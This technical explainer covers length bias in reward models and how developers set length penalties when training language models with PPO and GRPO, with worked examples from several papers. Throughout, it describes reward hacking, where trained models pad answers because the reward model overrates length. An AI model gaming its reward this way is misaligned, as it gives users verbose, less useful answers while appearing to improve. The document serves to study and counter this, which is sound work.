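# Length penalties and how to set their strength when training language models with PPO and a learned reward

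## Why do answers get longer under PPO, and where does a length penalty enter?

A length penalty lowers the reward for a language model's answer because of the answer's length. Developers use it in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers, receives a score for each, and shifts toward the kind of answer that scores well. Models trained this way tend to write longer answers than before, often without a matching gain in quality. Much of the cause is in the scores, which usually come from a second neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Such networks often score a longer answer above a shorter one of the same quality.

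### The training pipeline

A language model handles text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks; 100 English words are roughly 130 tokens. To write an answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, appends it and repeats until it draws a special token that ends the answer. The same probabilities therefore determine both wording and length, so a model that gives the end token slightly less probability at each position will write longer answers on any subject.

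A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train it to imitate good answers to prompts. Reinforcement learning starts from the resulting supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model.

Writing good answers by hand is expensive, and comparing two answers is cheaper. So developers collect preference data: a prompt x, an answer that won a comparison and an answer that lost it. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model. From these pairs they train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer y and returns a single number, R(x, y). The usual training rule, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into the probability that one answer beats the other:

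P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(R(x, y₁)) / [exp(R(x, y₁)) + exp(R(x, y₂))]

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible under this formula, which gives an answer scoring one point above its rival about a 73% chance of winning. The labels don't include the reason an answer won. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, attribute length bias to this omission, since content and length vary together in natural answers and ordinary comparisons cannot separate their effects.

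Proximal policy optimization (PPO) then trains the SFT model against the reward model. In each round, the model writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value model, predicts the score. PPO raises the probability of an answer's tokens if the answer scores above the prediction and lowers it if the answer scores below. "Proximal" refers to a limit on each step. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction from its value in the previous round, moving it further no longer improves the training objective.

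Nothing in this loop checks the reward model. If the reward model overrates some feature of answers, PPO will produce more of that feature. The standard safeguard is a charge for drifting away from the SFT model, so that PPO maximises

R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT)

Here π is the model in training and π_SFT is the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π_SFT's, and is zero when they agree. The KL coefficient β, which some papers write as λ, sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

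This objective has an exact solution, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use in their analysis of reward-model biases. The ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_SFT(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β)

When β is small, small differences in reward therefore change the probabilities of answers a lot. With β = 0.04, if one answer scores 0.1 higher than another, the ratio of their probabilities is exp(0.1 / 0.04) ≈ 12 times what it was under the SFT model. If the reward model adds even a tiny amount to the score for each extra sentence, the formula shifts probability heavily toward long answers. Real runs stop well short of this optimum, but they move toward it. Multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing β by that number, so suitable values for β and the length penalty depend on the scale of the particular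 reward model.

### How much of the gain is length?

Several groups had noticed between 2020 and 2023 that answers grow during PPO, and had mostly put it down to the algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, a study published in final form in 2024, measured how much of the improvement in reward the growth accounts for. They worked with Llama-7B, a model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, and three preference datasets about helpfulness:

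- WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons of long answers to open questions, with labels from people. Answers in it average 169 tokens.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions from the StackExchange sites, where the answer with more upvotes wins. The average is 236 tokens.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs from multi-turn conversations. Its labels are synthetic: a model wrote both answers, with prompts that steered one of them toward being unhelpful. The average is 45 tokens.

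Singhal and colleagues started from publicly available SFT models and ran PPO with β = 0.04 and batches of 64 answers, generally for 150 to 200 steps. To save computing, they trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA). They compared models on 500 held-out prompts per dataset, using the reward model's score and 12 simulated judges from the AlpacaFarm toolkit, which run on OpenAI models and pick the better of two answers. Against the SFT model, the PPO model won 58% of these comparisons on WebGPT, 58% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues warn that the judges may favour length, so the win rates alone don't show whether the longer answers were better.

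| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length, SFT model (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean answer length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of reward gain left within length buckets | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

Answers more than doubled in length on WebGPT and grew by about 60% on RLCD. The smaller rise on Stack understates the growth because generation at test time stopped at 256 tokens. The average of 257 means that practically every answer hit the cap, and Singhal and colleagues note that Stack answers tended to continue indefinitely after PPO. The WebGPT model also wrote well past the 156-token limit used in its training.

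To get the correlations in the table, Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt from the SFT model and scored them with the reward model. They computed the Pearson correlation between score and length within each set of eight, then averaged over prompts. Comparing answers to the same prompt matters because some questions need longer answers than others, and a pooled figure would mix that in. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship between length and score, and 1 means that score rises in a straight line with length. Values between 0.55 and 0.72 are high for a feature that the reward model was not meant to score.

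The bucket analysis is more informative than the correlation, which does not show that PPO exploited it. Singhal and colleagues sorted answers from the SFT and PPO models into buckets 20 tokens wide. They calculated the difference in average reward between the two models in each bucket, then averaged those differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bucket. This is the gain PPO achieved at a given length. Dividing it by the total gain gives the share that a shift toward longer answers does not explain.

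Suppose the SFT model writes 90% short answers with a mean reward of 0 and 10% long answers with a mean reward of 1. After PPO, the proportions reverse, and the mean reward for each length rises by 0.1. The overall mean reward rises from 0.1 to 1.0. Of that 0.9 gain, 0.1 (11%) comes from higher rewards at a fixed length, and the other 89% comes from writing long answers more often.

On WebGPT, PPO raised the reward almost entirely by producing longer answers, and only 2% of the gain remained when comparing answers of similar length. On Stack, about half the gain remained, perhaps because the SFT answers were already close to the length cap, or perhaps because technical questions give the reward model more to judge than length.

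These percentages are approximate because, on WebGPT and Stack, the SFT and PPO models wrote answers of such different lengths that few buckets held answers from both. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on runs with a larger KL coefficient, which kept lengths closer together, and got 15.1%, 56.5% and 19.1%. The reward gains used in this calculation (0.82, 0.89 and 0.94) also differ from the gaps between the average rewards that the paper reports elsewhere for the same models (0.70, 0.69 and 1.10). Despite these problems, the order of the datasets stays the same, and most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD still came with length. The analysis shows how PPO increased the reward, but not whether the longer answers were worse.

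### Why the reward model scores length

The preference data only mildly favor long answers, with the longer answer winning 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of comparisons in the three datasets. Yet the reward models' scores correlated with length far more strongly than those percentages would suggest. Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for several passes over the data and tracked the margin by which each preferred answer outscored its rival. For most pairs the margin stayed near zero, which means that the reward model learned little from them. In the few pairs with a large margin, the longer answer nearly always got the higher score, even when the model strongly favored the answer people had rejected. Length is easier to learn than most other patterns in the data, and the reward models appear to rely on it where they fail to learn those patterns. The WebGPT reward model agreed with the human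 labels 61.5% of the time, about six points better than always picking the longer answer.

Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on harmlessness data, where a brief refusal is often the safe choice. Its scores correlated negatively with length, at about −0.3, and PPO against it did not lengthen answers. This control was a small side experiment, but it suggests that PPO alone does not explain why answers get longer.

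### Newer models and newer reward models

The 2023 results come from one modest-sized base model, and both reward models and training algorithms have changed since. The newer evidence comes mostly from GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a successor to PPO that scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt and needs no value model. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, used GRPO to train two Qwen3 models against a learned reward model without controlling length. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 1,139 to 2,374 for the 4-billion-parameter model. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, saw much milder growth with GSPO, a related group-based algorithm. Average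 length rose from 3,792 to 4,207 tokens in Qwen3-4B and from 6,571 to 7,199 in the larger GLM-4.7-Flash. These counts include the reasoning that the models write before the answer, so the visible answers may have grown by more or less than the roughly 10% in the totals.

The evidence on reward models is more mixed. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a standard reward model from Qwen2.5-7B and found that it agreed with the human choice in 80.7% of pairs where people had preferred the longer answer, but in only 56.9% where they had preferred the shorter. Its scores rose almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether five published reward models would still rank a correct answer to a school mathematics problem above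 a wrong one when the correct answer was padded to nearly three times its length. All five showed some length-related bias. An older model favoured padding, while several recent ones, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, scored padded correct answers lower. Across the five, the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt averaged about 0.10 in absolute value, far below the 2023 figures.

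Better reward models have not fully solved the problem. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of those five, is the reward model that Li and colleagues used when their answers doubled in length, and Fein and colleagues count it among the models that overcorrect against verbosity on the mathematics problems. A weak link between length and score on a fixed set of answers evidently does not guarantee stable lengths once training optimises against that score. One likely reason is that optimisation magnifies small differences in reward, as the exponential in the formula above implies. Another is that training leads the model to produce answers with lengths and styles that the test answers did not cover.

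### Length can carry information

Some of the extra length is useful and some is not, as two examples from Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT runs show. Asked why adults do not roll out of bed, the SFT model gave one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, the answer was seven sentences long, digressed into safety concerns and medical conditions, and concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. Asked which of four mixtures a magnet would separate, the SFT model answered paper and plastic cups. The PPO model correctly answered iron and aluminium nails and explained why the other mixtures would not work.

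Benchmark results are similarly mixed. In the runs by Li and colleagues, both Qwen3 models scored higher on Arena-Hard-Auto as their answers doubled in length. On AlpacaEval, which also tests general instructions, the smaller model's score fell from 40.1 to 33.9 as its answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens. Zhao and colleagues, whose method removes length from the reward model's score, concede that people often like detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, so length and preference may be truly related.

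Developers therefore want to remove the part of the score that an answer gains from extra text that doesn't help the reader, rather than make answers as short as possible. Rewarding brevity for its own sake would repeat the original mistake in the opposite direction, as some reward models already do when they give lower scores to correct but padded solutions. No one can directly observe how much of a score comes from unhelpful length, so every method of length control relies on a guess about it.

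### Where in the pipeline length can be restrained

Developers can first address length in the preference data. They can drop pairs until longer answers win no more often than shorter ones, or add pairs that separate length from content. Kim and colleagues add pairs by rewriting answers to change the length while keeping the meaning, and writing others that keep the length while changing the content. Balancing alone does not always work. When Singhal and colleagues evened out the lengths on RLCD, the correlation between reward and length only dropped from 0.67 to 0.62.

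Another option is to change the reward model. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, split the reward model into two parts during training, one meant to absorb the effect of length so that the other could learn what people wanted. Either approach means training a new reward model, and a team that uses someone else's may not have the data or budget to do so.

Once the reward model is fixed, a developer can still control length in two places. One is the KL term. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the SFT model in every respect, including length, so it also restrains changes the developer wanted. The other is the reward passed to PPO, which is where a length penalty enters. The reward model scores the answer, the training code counts the tokens and lowers the score by some rule, and PPO learns from the reduced score. The rule may subtract an amount for each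 token, subtract only for tokens past a limit, or scale the whole reward down as the answer grows. All of these leave the reward model and its data unchanged and need very little code, but a token count cannot distinguish the seven sentences about rolling out of bed from the explanation of the magnet.

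## How does a cost per token work inside PPO?

The simplest length penalty subtracts the same amount of reward for every token in the answer:

R′(x, y) = R(x, y) − α · len(y)

Here len(y) is the number of tokens in the answer, and α is the penalty per token, in the reward model's units. PPO trains on R′ in place of R. At α = 0.005, an answer that is 100 tokens longer than another must score more than 0.5 higher on R to receive a higher R′. The penalty therefore discourages extra text only when that text raises the reward model's score by less than α per token.

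### A worked example

In Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT runs, the SFT model's answers averaged 100 tokens with a reward of −0.45, and the PPO model's answers averaged 230 tokens with a reward of 0.25. Suppose these were two answers to the same prompt.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length (tokens) | 100 | 230 |
| Reward without a penalty | −0.45 | 0.25 |
| Penalised reward at α = 0.005 | −0.95 | −0.90 |
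| Penalised reward at α = 0.006 | −1.05 | −1.13 |

At 0.005 the long answer still scores 0.05 higher, and at 0.006 the short one scores 0.08 higher. The break-even cost is the difference in reward divided by the difference in length, 0.70 / 130, or about 0.0054 per token. For any pair, the longer answer scores higher if its extra reward per extra token exceeds α.

The figures in this example are averages over 500 prompts, and the change in reward per extra token could be much larger or smaller for a real pair of answers. The example also leaves out the KL term. Because training limited answers to 156 tokens, PPO would never have penalized the last 74 tokens of a 230-token answer.

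In the exact solution of the PPO objective with the KL term, the length penalty multiplies an answer's probability by exp(−α · len(y) / β), a factor of exp(−α/β) per token. With β = 0.04 and α = 0.005, that factor is about 0.88. Without a penalty, the 0.70 gap in reward would multiply the odds of the long answer over the short one by about 40 million relative to the SFT model. With the penalty, the odds rise only 3.5 times at α = 0.005 and fall to 0.14 times their SFT level at α = 0.006. Real runs respond less abruptly, but a small increase in α can still switch training from favoring longer answers to favoring shorter ones.

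The effect of α also depends on the shape of the reward curve. Suppose each token adds 0.01 to the score up to 100 tokens and nothing after that, a simplified version of the curve that Zhao and colleagues measured. The best length is then 100 tokens if α is below 0.01 and as short as possible if α is above it. No value of α would make 60 tokens the best length, and only the KL term would hold answers in between. A curve that flattens gradually is easier to work with, because raising α then shortens the best length a little at a time.

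### One penalty, several notations

Papers write the additive penalty in different ways. Singhal and colleagues used

R′ = R + (1 − len(y)/N) · σ

They describe N as a maximum length that PPO should not exceed. Multiplying out the bracket gives

R′ = R + σ − (σ/N) · len(y)

The length term adds a constant σ to the reward and subtracts σ/N for each token. An answer of N tokens keeps its original reward, a shorter one gets a bonus and a longer one gets a penalty. Each extra token lowers the reward by the same amount at any length, so the pressure to write less continues below N. N controls the strength of the penalty, and halving it doubles the amount subtracted per token.

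In their appendix, Singhal and colleagues call N a "length center" and set it near the average length of the SFT model's answers: 50 tokens for RLCD, 100 for WebGPT and 200 for Stack. With equal σ, the penalty per token would be four times as large on RLCD as on Stack. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, used the same formula for a PPO baseline, with N = 250 for dialogue and N = 100 for summaries. They call N the "maximum allowable length", although the formula penalizes length without capping it.

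The other factor, σ, is a moving average of the standard deviation of the reward in each batch. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around their mean, and averaging over recent batches keeps one unusual batch from changing the cost per token abruptly. If another reward model gave the same rankings with scores ten times as large, σ and the cost per token would also be ten times as large. The KL coefficient β would not adjust automatically and would have to be set again. In the WebGPT illustration with N = 100, the short answer would get the higher total reward once σ exceeded about 0.54.

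*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that σ is the wrong quantity for removing length bias. To cancel a straight-line relationship between reward and length, the cost per token has to equal the slope of the line, ρσ/σ_len. Here ρ is the correlation between reward and length, and σ_len is the standard deviation of answer lengths. Singhal and colleagues' cost of σ/N equals this slope only if N = σ_len/ρ. With the WebGPT correlation of 0.72 and an assumed σ_len of 50 tokens, N would have to be about 69. The spread of scores in a batch, σ, may also be wide because some prompts score higher than others, which has nothing to do with length.

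The slope changes during training as the model's answers change. Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted α · len(y) from the reward with a constant, hand-tuned α instead of trying to track the slope. A constant is easy to interpret but must be retuned for each reward model. They also point out that a linear penalty can remove only a linear correlation, so any curved relationship between reward and length remains.

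Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, subtracted [½(len(y)/300) − ½] from the reward and called 300 the target length. This is a penalty of 1/600, or about 0.0017, per token, with a constant of ½ added back. It matches Singhal and colleagues' formula with N = 300 and σ fixed at ½. Wang and Xiong used it with GRPO in a comparison run that trained Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, against a learned reward model.

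| Source | Penalised reward | Cost per token | Length with no net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | R − α · len | α | 0 |
| Singhal and colleagues, Miao and colleagues | R + (1 − len/N) · σ | σ/N | N |
| Wang and Xiong | R − (½ · len/300 − ½) | 1/600 | 300 |

Adding a constant such as σ to every answer's reward makes little difference, because the value model learns to predict the extra reward and the gap between an answer's score and its prediction ends up the same as before. Until the value model catches up, answers score higher than predicted, and PPO raises the probability of whatever the model writes. GRPO avoids this delay because the constant cancels when it compares answers within a group. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) relies on this cancellation to add its length term to 1, whereas other methods subtract theirs from 1.

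The constant cancels only if it is the same for every answer in the comparison. In tasks with checkable answers, developers may apply the length term only to correct answers, and the constant then sets how far a correct answer's reward stays above a wrong answer's. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* warns that rewards are smaller in the subtracted form, so a high coefficient can push the reward of a long, correct answer toward zero.

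### When PPO charges for length

PPO needs a reward for every token, but the reward model gives only one score for the whole answer. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, implementations usually put that score on the last token and spread the KL penalty over all the tokens. A length penalty can follow either pattern, subtracting α · len(y) at the last token or α at each token.

Both schemes add up to the same total if the training code counts later rewards in full. The code multiplies each later reward by a discount factor, γ, once for every token of distance from the current position. At γ = 1, which Chen and colleagues used, a 230-token answer loses 230α under either scheme.

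When γ is below 1, a lump penalty at the end of the answer is no longer equivalent to a running penalty on each token. At γ = 0.99, the lump penalty for a 100-token answer, discounted to the first token, is about 37α. For a 230-token answer it is only about 23α, because the larger penalty arrives later, so the lump penalty favors the longer answer. The running penalties for the same two answers are about 63α and 90α, so the longer answer is still penalized more, although much less than 2.3 times as much. Discounting shrinks the reward model's score in the same way as the lump penalty.

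Training also has to work out which tokens made the answer long. The value model helps with this by predicting, at every position, the reward still to come. Most PPO implementations for language models combine those predictions through generalised advantage estimation (GAE). For each token t, GAE first computes the surprise:

δ_t = r_t + γ · V_{t+1} − V_t

Here r_t is the reward at that token, V_t is the value model's prediction just before the token and V_{t+1} is its prediction just after. The token's advantage, which sets how strongly PPO raises or lowers its probability, is a weighted sum of its own surprise and all later ones:

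A_t = δ_t + (γλ) · δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² · δ_{t+2} + …

This λ is unrelated to the KL coefficient that some papers also call λ. Chen and colleagues, Miao and colleagues, and Wang and Xiong (in their PPO baseline) all used λ = 0.95. At that value, with γ = 1, a surprise 14 tokens later gets about half the weight of one at the current token, and a surprise 100 tokens later gets less than 1%.

With γ = 1 and an accurate value model, the lump and running charges produce identical advantages. In both cases, the length part of δ_t is −α times the change in the expected length of the answer. Suppose the model writes "First," and the expected length rises from 80 tokens to 160. At α = 0.005, the length part of δ_t for "First," is −0.4, even though the model has not yet written the extra 80 tokens. The running charge has already penalized the tokens written so far, but that penalty is the same for every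 continuation, so it does not affect the comparison between them.

If the value model has learned nothing about length, the two charges give very different advantages. In a 230-token answer with α = 0.005, γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the length term under a lump charge contributes −1.15 to the advantage of the last token, about −0.09 to that of a token 50 positions earlier and about −0.007 to that of a token 100 positions earlier. The token that ended the answer gets the largest penalty, so PPO would make the model less likely to stop there. Under a running charge, the length term contributes −0.005 for the last token and about −0.1 for each token far from the end. Continuing is then penalized more than stopping, as the developer intended. The lump charge therefore depends more on how quickly the value model learns to predict length.

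A small positive reward on each token, the reverse of a length penalty, can make answers longer during PPO. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025), which trains models from example answers without human preference labels, tried a reward on each token and found that answers became unnaturally long. Almost every token earned zero or more, so the total tended to rise with length, and the token that ends the answer received no distinct signal. Computing a single reward for the whole answer and placing it on the end token stopped the growth. That change altered both the size and the timing of the reward, so the result does not show that per-token penalties are worse than a single penalty at the end.

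### The case for token-level length signals

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, argue for separating length from quality completely. They train a network to predict, after each token, how much of the answer remains. Its target is the sum, discounted by γ, of a small negative reward, −(1 − γ), on each remaining token. With L − t tokens left, the target is −(1 − γ^(L−t)), which lies between −1 and 0 and rises toward 0 as the answer nears its end.

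They propose using this network as a second value model in PPO, next to the ordinary one. Each has its own surprises and advantages, and the two advantages combine as

A_total = A_task + s · A_len

where s sets the strength of the length penalty. Zhang and colleagues give several reasons to prefer this to subtracting α · len(y) at the end. Every token gets an immediate signal about length, and the ordinary value model no longer has to predict quality and length together, which should make its predictions less noisy. A developer can also change s during a run without changing what either network has to predict. With a single value model, raising α makes its existing predictions wrong until it learns the new cost.

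These benefits concern how quickly and steadily PPO learns. With γ = 1 and an accurate value model, a lump charge assigns the same credit as a cost per token, as the "First," example showed. Zhang and colleagues ran no reinforcement learning, so the advantage of a cost per token over a lump charge is a prediction. Their experiments support one premise of it, that length is predictable early. Given only the prompt, their largest model, with 32 billion parameters, predicted length with average relative errors of 9.8% on mathematics, 14.9% on code and 17.1% on instruction following.

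The discounted target also makes each extra token add less to the cost than the one before. At γ = 0.99, growing from 100 to 230 tokens adds about 0.27 to the cost, while growing from 1,000 to 1,130 adds almost nothing. A γ closer to 1 pushes this flattening out to longer answers, but the cost per token never becomes constant. The network also predicts lengths for the model that generated its training data, and Zhang and colleagues do not assume that its predictions hold after large changes to that model. Because a length penalty is meant to change how long the model's answers are, a PPO run would probably have to keep updating the predictor.

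The same appendix also describes using the network for potential-based reward shaping, which is easy to confuse with a length penalty. The shaping adds a bonus at each token that moves closer to the end of the answer and a penalty at each token that moves further away. These amounts cancel over a whole answer, except for a term that depends only on the prompt. The shaping may help PPO learn, but it doesn't change which answer is best, so it would not correct a reward model that overrates long answers.

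### Clipping and normalisation

Training code often alters the reward before PPO uses it. Reward clipping replaces any score above c with c and any score below −c with −c, which limits how much the model can gain from an extreme score. Chen and colleagues tried c = 2 and c = 4. They clipped only the reward model's score, then subtracted the KL and length terms.

If the code instead subtracts the penalty first and then clips the result, with c = 2 and α = 0.005, an answer that scores 3 can be up to 200 tokens long without losing any reward, because clipping would have removed that extra point anyway. An answer that scores −1 reaches the floor of −2 at 200 tokens, and further tokens don't lower its reward. The penalty therefore stops discouraging length in rambling, low-scoring answers, which are the ones a developer most wants to shorten.

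Subtracting the penalty after clipping keeps the penalty per token constant at every length, but the total reward can fall below −c. Chen and colleagues allow answers of up to 512 tokens in their PPO experiments. At α = 0.005, an answer of that length would lose 2.56, which is more than the maximum clipped reward when c = 2. Clipping also removes any reward above c, while the penalty still applies to the tokens that earned it. Together, clipping and the penalty therefore reduce the reward for long, high-scoring answers by more than the penalty alone would.

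Reward normalisation subtracts the average score μ and divides by the standard deviation σ, using running estimates from recent batches. Singhal and colleagues call this reward scaling and tested it separately from their length penalty. A developer who combines the two has to decide whether to apply the penalty before or after normalising.

If the code normalises the reward before subtracting the penalty, α is measured in standard deviations of reward per token. In the WebGPT illustration, when σ = 0.5, the reward gap of 0.70 becomes 1.4 and the break-even α doubles to about 0.0108. When σ = 2, the gap becomes 0.35 and the break-even α falls to 0.0027. An α of 0.005 would therefore leave the long answer ahead when σ = 0.5 and behind when σ = 2. Singhal and colleagues' penalty gives the same balance between reward and length as normalising and then subtracting 1/N per token, because dividing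 their formula by σ gives R/σ + 1 − len(y)/N.

If the code subtracts the length penalty before normalising, normalisation rescales the reward and the penalty together, so the balance between them does not change. It does not rescale the KL term. Where reward and length are correlated, a well-chosen penalty narrows the spread of rewards, so the code divides by a smaller number. With a correlation of 0.72, removing the whole linear effect of length leaves 69% of the original standard deviation. Normalisation would then enlarge the remaining differences by a factor of about 1.44, which has the same effect as dividing the KL coefficient β by 1.44. Turning on the penalty would therefore also loosen the KL constraint, even with β unchanged.

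GRPO normalises rewards within each group of answers to the same prompt, which can remove most of the penalty's effect when groups are small. Wang and Xiong sampled two answers per prompt. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation then always gives advantages of equal size and opposite sign, however large the gap between the rewards. Their penalty therefore mattered only when it changed which answer scored higher. If one answer was 120 tokens longer, the penalty lowered its reward by 0.2 relative to the other. If the longer answer was ahead by 0.3 before the penalty, the update was the same as it would have been without one. If it was ahead by only 0.1, the penalty put it behind. The penalty has a smoother effect in larger groups, because it can also change the relative distances between several answers.

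### Adding the penalty to a training library

Most teams take the PPO or GRPO loop from an open-source library. Singhal and colleagues used TRL, Hugging Face's reinforcement learning library, Chen and colleagues used DeepSpeed-Chat, and Wang and Xiong used OpenRLHF. All three papers present the penalty as arithmetic on the reward, and none names a library setting for it. Wang and Xiong do credit OpenRLHF for their KL estimate and the exact form of their advantage calculation.

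Developers can most easily add a token penalty in the function that returns the reward model's score. Any later clipping or normalisation then applies to the penalised reward, which weakens the penalty when clipping is on. Subtracting the penalty after those steps, as Chen and colleagues' formula does, may require changing the training loop.

Scoring a few saved answers with and without the penalty shows whether a codebase applies it before or after clipping and normalisation. With γ = 1, turning on a fixed α should lower the summed rewards of each answer by exactly α · len(y). If the rewards of long or extreme-scoring answers fall by less, clipping has removed part of the penalty. If the reduction per token varies from batch to batch, normalisation has rescaled the penalty.

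## What changes if only overlong answers are charged?

A cost on every token presses on a 40-token answer as hard as on a 400-token one. A developer who objects only to the 400-token answer can instead set a threshold T and leave the reward alone below it. In the simplest overlong-only penalty, an answer longer than T loses a fixed amount F:

R′(x, y) = R(x, y) − F if len(y) > T, and R(x, y) otherwise

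This is the hard version, because it applies the full penalty once an answer is one token past T. The soft version increases the penalty gradually over a range of tokens, starting near zero.

### The pull toward the threshold

An overlong-only penalty does not offset the reward model's bias toward length below T. In the WebGPT illustration, a penalty of 0.005 on every token cancels nearly all of the 0.0054 that each extra token adds to the reward. If only overlong answers are penalized, each extra token still adds the full 0.0054 until the answer reaches T, and the next token incurs a penalty of F, so the best length is T.

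The exact solution of the PPO objective shows roughly how strongly training pushes answers toward T. With β = 0.04, each extra token up to T multiplies an answer's probability by about 1.14 relative to the SFT model. If the SFT model's lengths were spread evenly just below T, the average answer would stop about seven tokens short of it. Real runs are less precise because a model that samples its tokens can't control length that closely. But if the reward model favors length, choosing T nearly sets the length of the answers. A padded answer just under T will still score higher than a good answer half as long.

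A fixed penalty F can also be too small to keep answers from running past T. If the reward model's score rises by 0.0054 per token, an answer that runs 93 tokens past T gains enough to cancel a penalty of 0.5, and any longer answer scores higher than one that stopped at T. F therefore has to exceed the most the reward model could add between T and the generation cap, the length at which the training code stops the model.

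### The ramp

A hard fine gives the same result for an answer one token over the limit as for one thousands of tokens over. If all of a model's answers run over, the fine gives PPO no reason to prefer the shorter ones among them. A ramp does, because it ranks them. With a starting length S, a width W and a height c, the penalty is

- 0 if len(y) ≤ S
- c · (len(y) − S) / W if S < len(y) ≤ S + W
- c if len(y) > S + W

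Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University introduced this form in *DAPO* (2025), where they trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems with a variant of GRPO. A checker gave a reward of +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for any other. The researchers set S = 16,384, W = 4,096 and c = 1, so the ramp ends at the generation cap of 20,480 tokens.

The paper writes S, the length at which the ramp starts, as L_max − L_cache. The code in verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for the training library that the team used, subtracts the 4,096 from the cap of 20,480, so the ramp starts at 16,384. The paper calls 16,384 the "expected maximum length", which a reader could mistake for L_max and so start the ramp at 12,288. The code also omits the flat part of the formula, since no answer can exceed the cap.

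Mistral, a French AI company, used the same ramp with GRPO for its first reasoning model, described in *Magistral* (2025). Mistral set c to only 0.1, with the stated purpose of signaling to the model that the hard cutoff is near. The table compares the penalties at four lengths, using 16,384 and 4,096 for both ramps. The second column shows a constant per-token penalty that would reach the same total of 1 at the cap.

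| Answer length (tokens) | Cost on every token | Hard fine of 1 past 16,384 | Ramp, c = 1 | Ramp, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16,384 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 17,408 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 20,480 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Neither penalty grows large enough for a wrong answer to score higher than a correct one. With *DAPO*'s settings, a correct answer that uses the full 20,480 tokens gets 1 − 1 = 0, and a short wrong answer gets −1. In *Magistral*, a correct answer earns 1.0 in total, including 0.1 for following the required format. At the length cap, its reward falls to 0.9, while a short, well-formatted wrong answer gets 0.1.

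GRPO's normalisation can make a tiny length penalty as strong as a large one. Suppose all 16 answers to an easy prompt are correct and one runs slightly into the ramp. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of about −3.9, whether its penalty was 0.001 or 1. The full DAPO algorithm avoids this case by discarding groups in which every answer is correct or every answer is wrong. Mistral's version divides by the standard deviation of a whole minibatch, so a small penalty stays small relative to the reward difference between right and wrong answers.

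These numbers do not apply to a learned reward. Inside the ramp with c = 1, each token lowers the reward by 1/4,096, or about 0.00024. The reward in the WebGPT illustration rose 22 times faster than that, so the language model would gain by writing through the whole ramp. A ramp discourages longer answers only if c/W exceeds the reward that the reward model adds per token.

### Caps and missing end tokens

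Training usually penalizes answers that reach the generation cap, even when the developer wants no length penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that training code imposes this cap to use the hardware efficiently. An answer that reaches the cap is cut off, often mid-sentence, and lacks the special token that ends a finished answer.

The missing end token matters because the reward model's score is read at that token's position. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which reproduces OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts, explains that reward-model training corrects the network's output only at that position. Outputs at other positions have no defined meaning, and they were almost always negative in the examples inspected. PPO still needs a reward for a truncated summary, so the reproduction gives every summary without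 an end token a fixed reward of −1. The paper calls this the "EOS trick", after the end-of-sequence token, and notes that it also encourages concise answers. It suggests, but could not confirm, that OpenAI did the same, since OpenAI's released model always finished within its 48-token limit.

This fine is a hard overlong-only penalty with its threshold at the cap. The size varies between codebases, and so does the rule:

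- The summarisation reproduction replaces the score with −1.
- *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) sets the reward to a large negative number, with −10.0 as the example.
- TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues used, has a setting for it. According to Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the library's documentation, the setting subtracts a fixed amount from the score, and the sample commands use 1.0.

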